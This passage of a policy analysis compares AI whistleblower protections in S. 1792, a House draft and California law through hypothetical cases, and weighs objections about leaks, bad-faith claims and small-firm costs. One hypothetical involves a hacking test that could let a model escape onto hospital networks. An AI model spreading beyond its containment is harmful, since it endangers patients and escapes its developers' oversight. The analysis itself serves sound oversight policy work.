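The San Francisco researcher who warned her manager that a hacking test could release a model onto hospital networks would do much better under S. 1792 than under current law. The bill would protect her whatever her job, and five likely deaths could be enough harm to qualify. The remaining doubt is whether the company had already failed to respond appropriately. If managers knew about the connection to the hospitals and had scheduled the test anyway, she should have a good claim. Under the House draft, her claim would depend on the cross-reference to the law for federal employees.

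If she took the warning to METR instead, neither text would clearly protect her. She might argue that METR counts as an investigator working for the company, but that argument is weak if METR is independent and unpaid.

The contractor who told California's attorney general that a company had skipped a test required by its framework would have a better chance than she has now, since S. 1792 and the House draft both cover contractors and neither limits reports to federal agencies. But because skipping the test violates California law rather than federal law, under S. 1792 she would need to show that she reasonably believed the skipped test left a substantial and specific danger unaddressed. The House draft might make the company's duty under California law unenforceable, although skipping the test could violate one of the draft's own rules on safety frameworks.

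### Objections to broader protection

One objection is that broader protection would spread dangerous information. An employee worried about biological weapons might send a member of Congress a model's most detailed answers, and S. 1792 doesn't require her to use a secure channel or leave out details the recipient doesn't need. Supporters can reply that the bill protects reports only to officials and people inside the company. That addresses most of the concern about leaks to competitors and the press, but it doesn't make a congressional office's email secure. Designating an agency to receive reports through a protected system would reduce the risk without narrowing the right to report.

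The objection is stronger against the proposal by Gitau and colleagues to protect public disclosure when official channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent. They exclude classified information, but most of what an AI company knows about dangerous capabilities isn't classified, so the rule would also need to exclude model weights and instructions that could help someone cause mass harm. With those limits, it could still protect an employee who tells a newspaper that a company is about to release a model that failed its safety tests.

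Employers also worry about strategic complaints, and double back pay makes a doubtful claim more valuable. The main safeguard is the same-action defense. AIR21's procedures also let the Labor Department order an employee who complains in bad faith to pay up to $1,000 of the employer's legal fees, but that is probably too little to deter a highly paid engineer.

Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI defended SB 53's narrow coverage partly as a guard against unfair claims. He also endorsed S. 1792, which covers every employee and contractor, calling it a "vital safety valve". He may have accepted the limit in California only to get a law passed, but his endorsement of S. 1792 suggests that the risk of unfair claims does not justify such narrow coverage everywhere.

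The cost to small firms is a fair concern, because the bill covers far more than frontier AI. A shop with ten employees that used AI to plan shifts could face a claim if it dismissed someone who said the software violated federal wage law. If that employee earned $60,000 a year and was out of work for a year, the shop could owe $120,000 in double back pay, plus legal fees. Congress could limit double damages to larger companies and make small ones liable only for ordinary back pay. Exempting small companies entirely would be a mistake, since a startup with 20 employees can train or release a dangerous model, and its engineers would have fewer colleagues to turn to.
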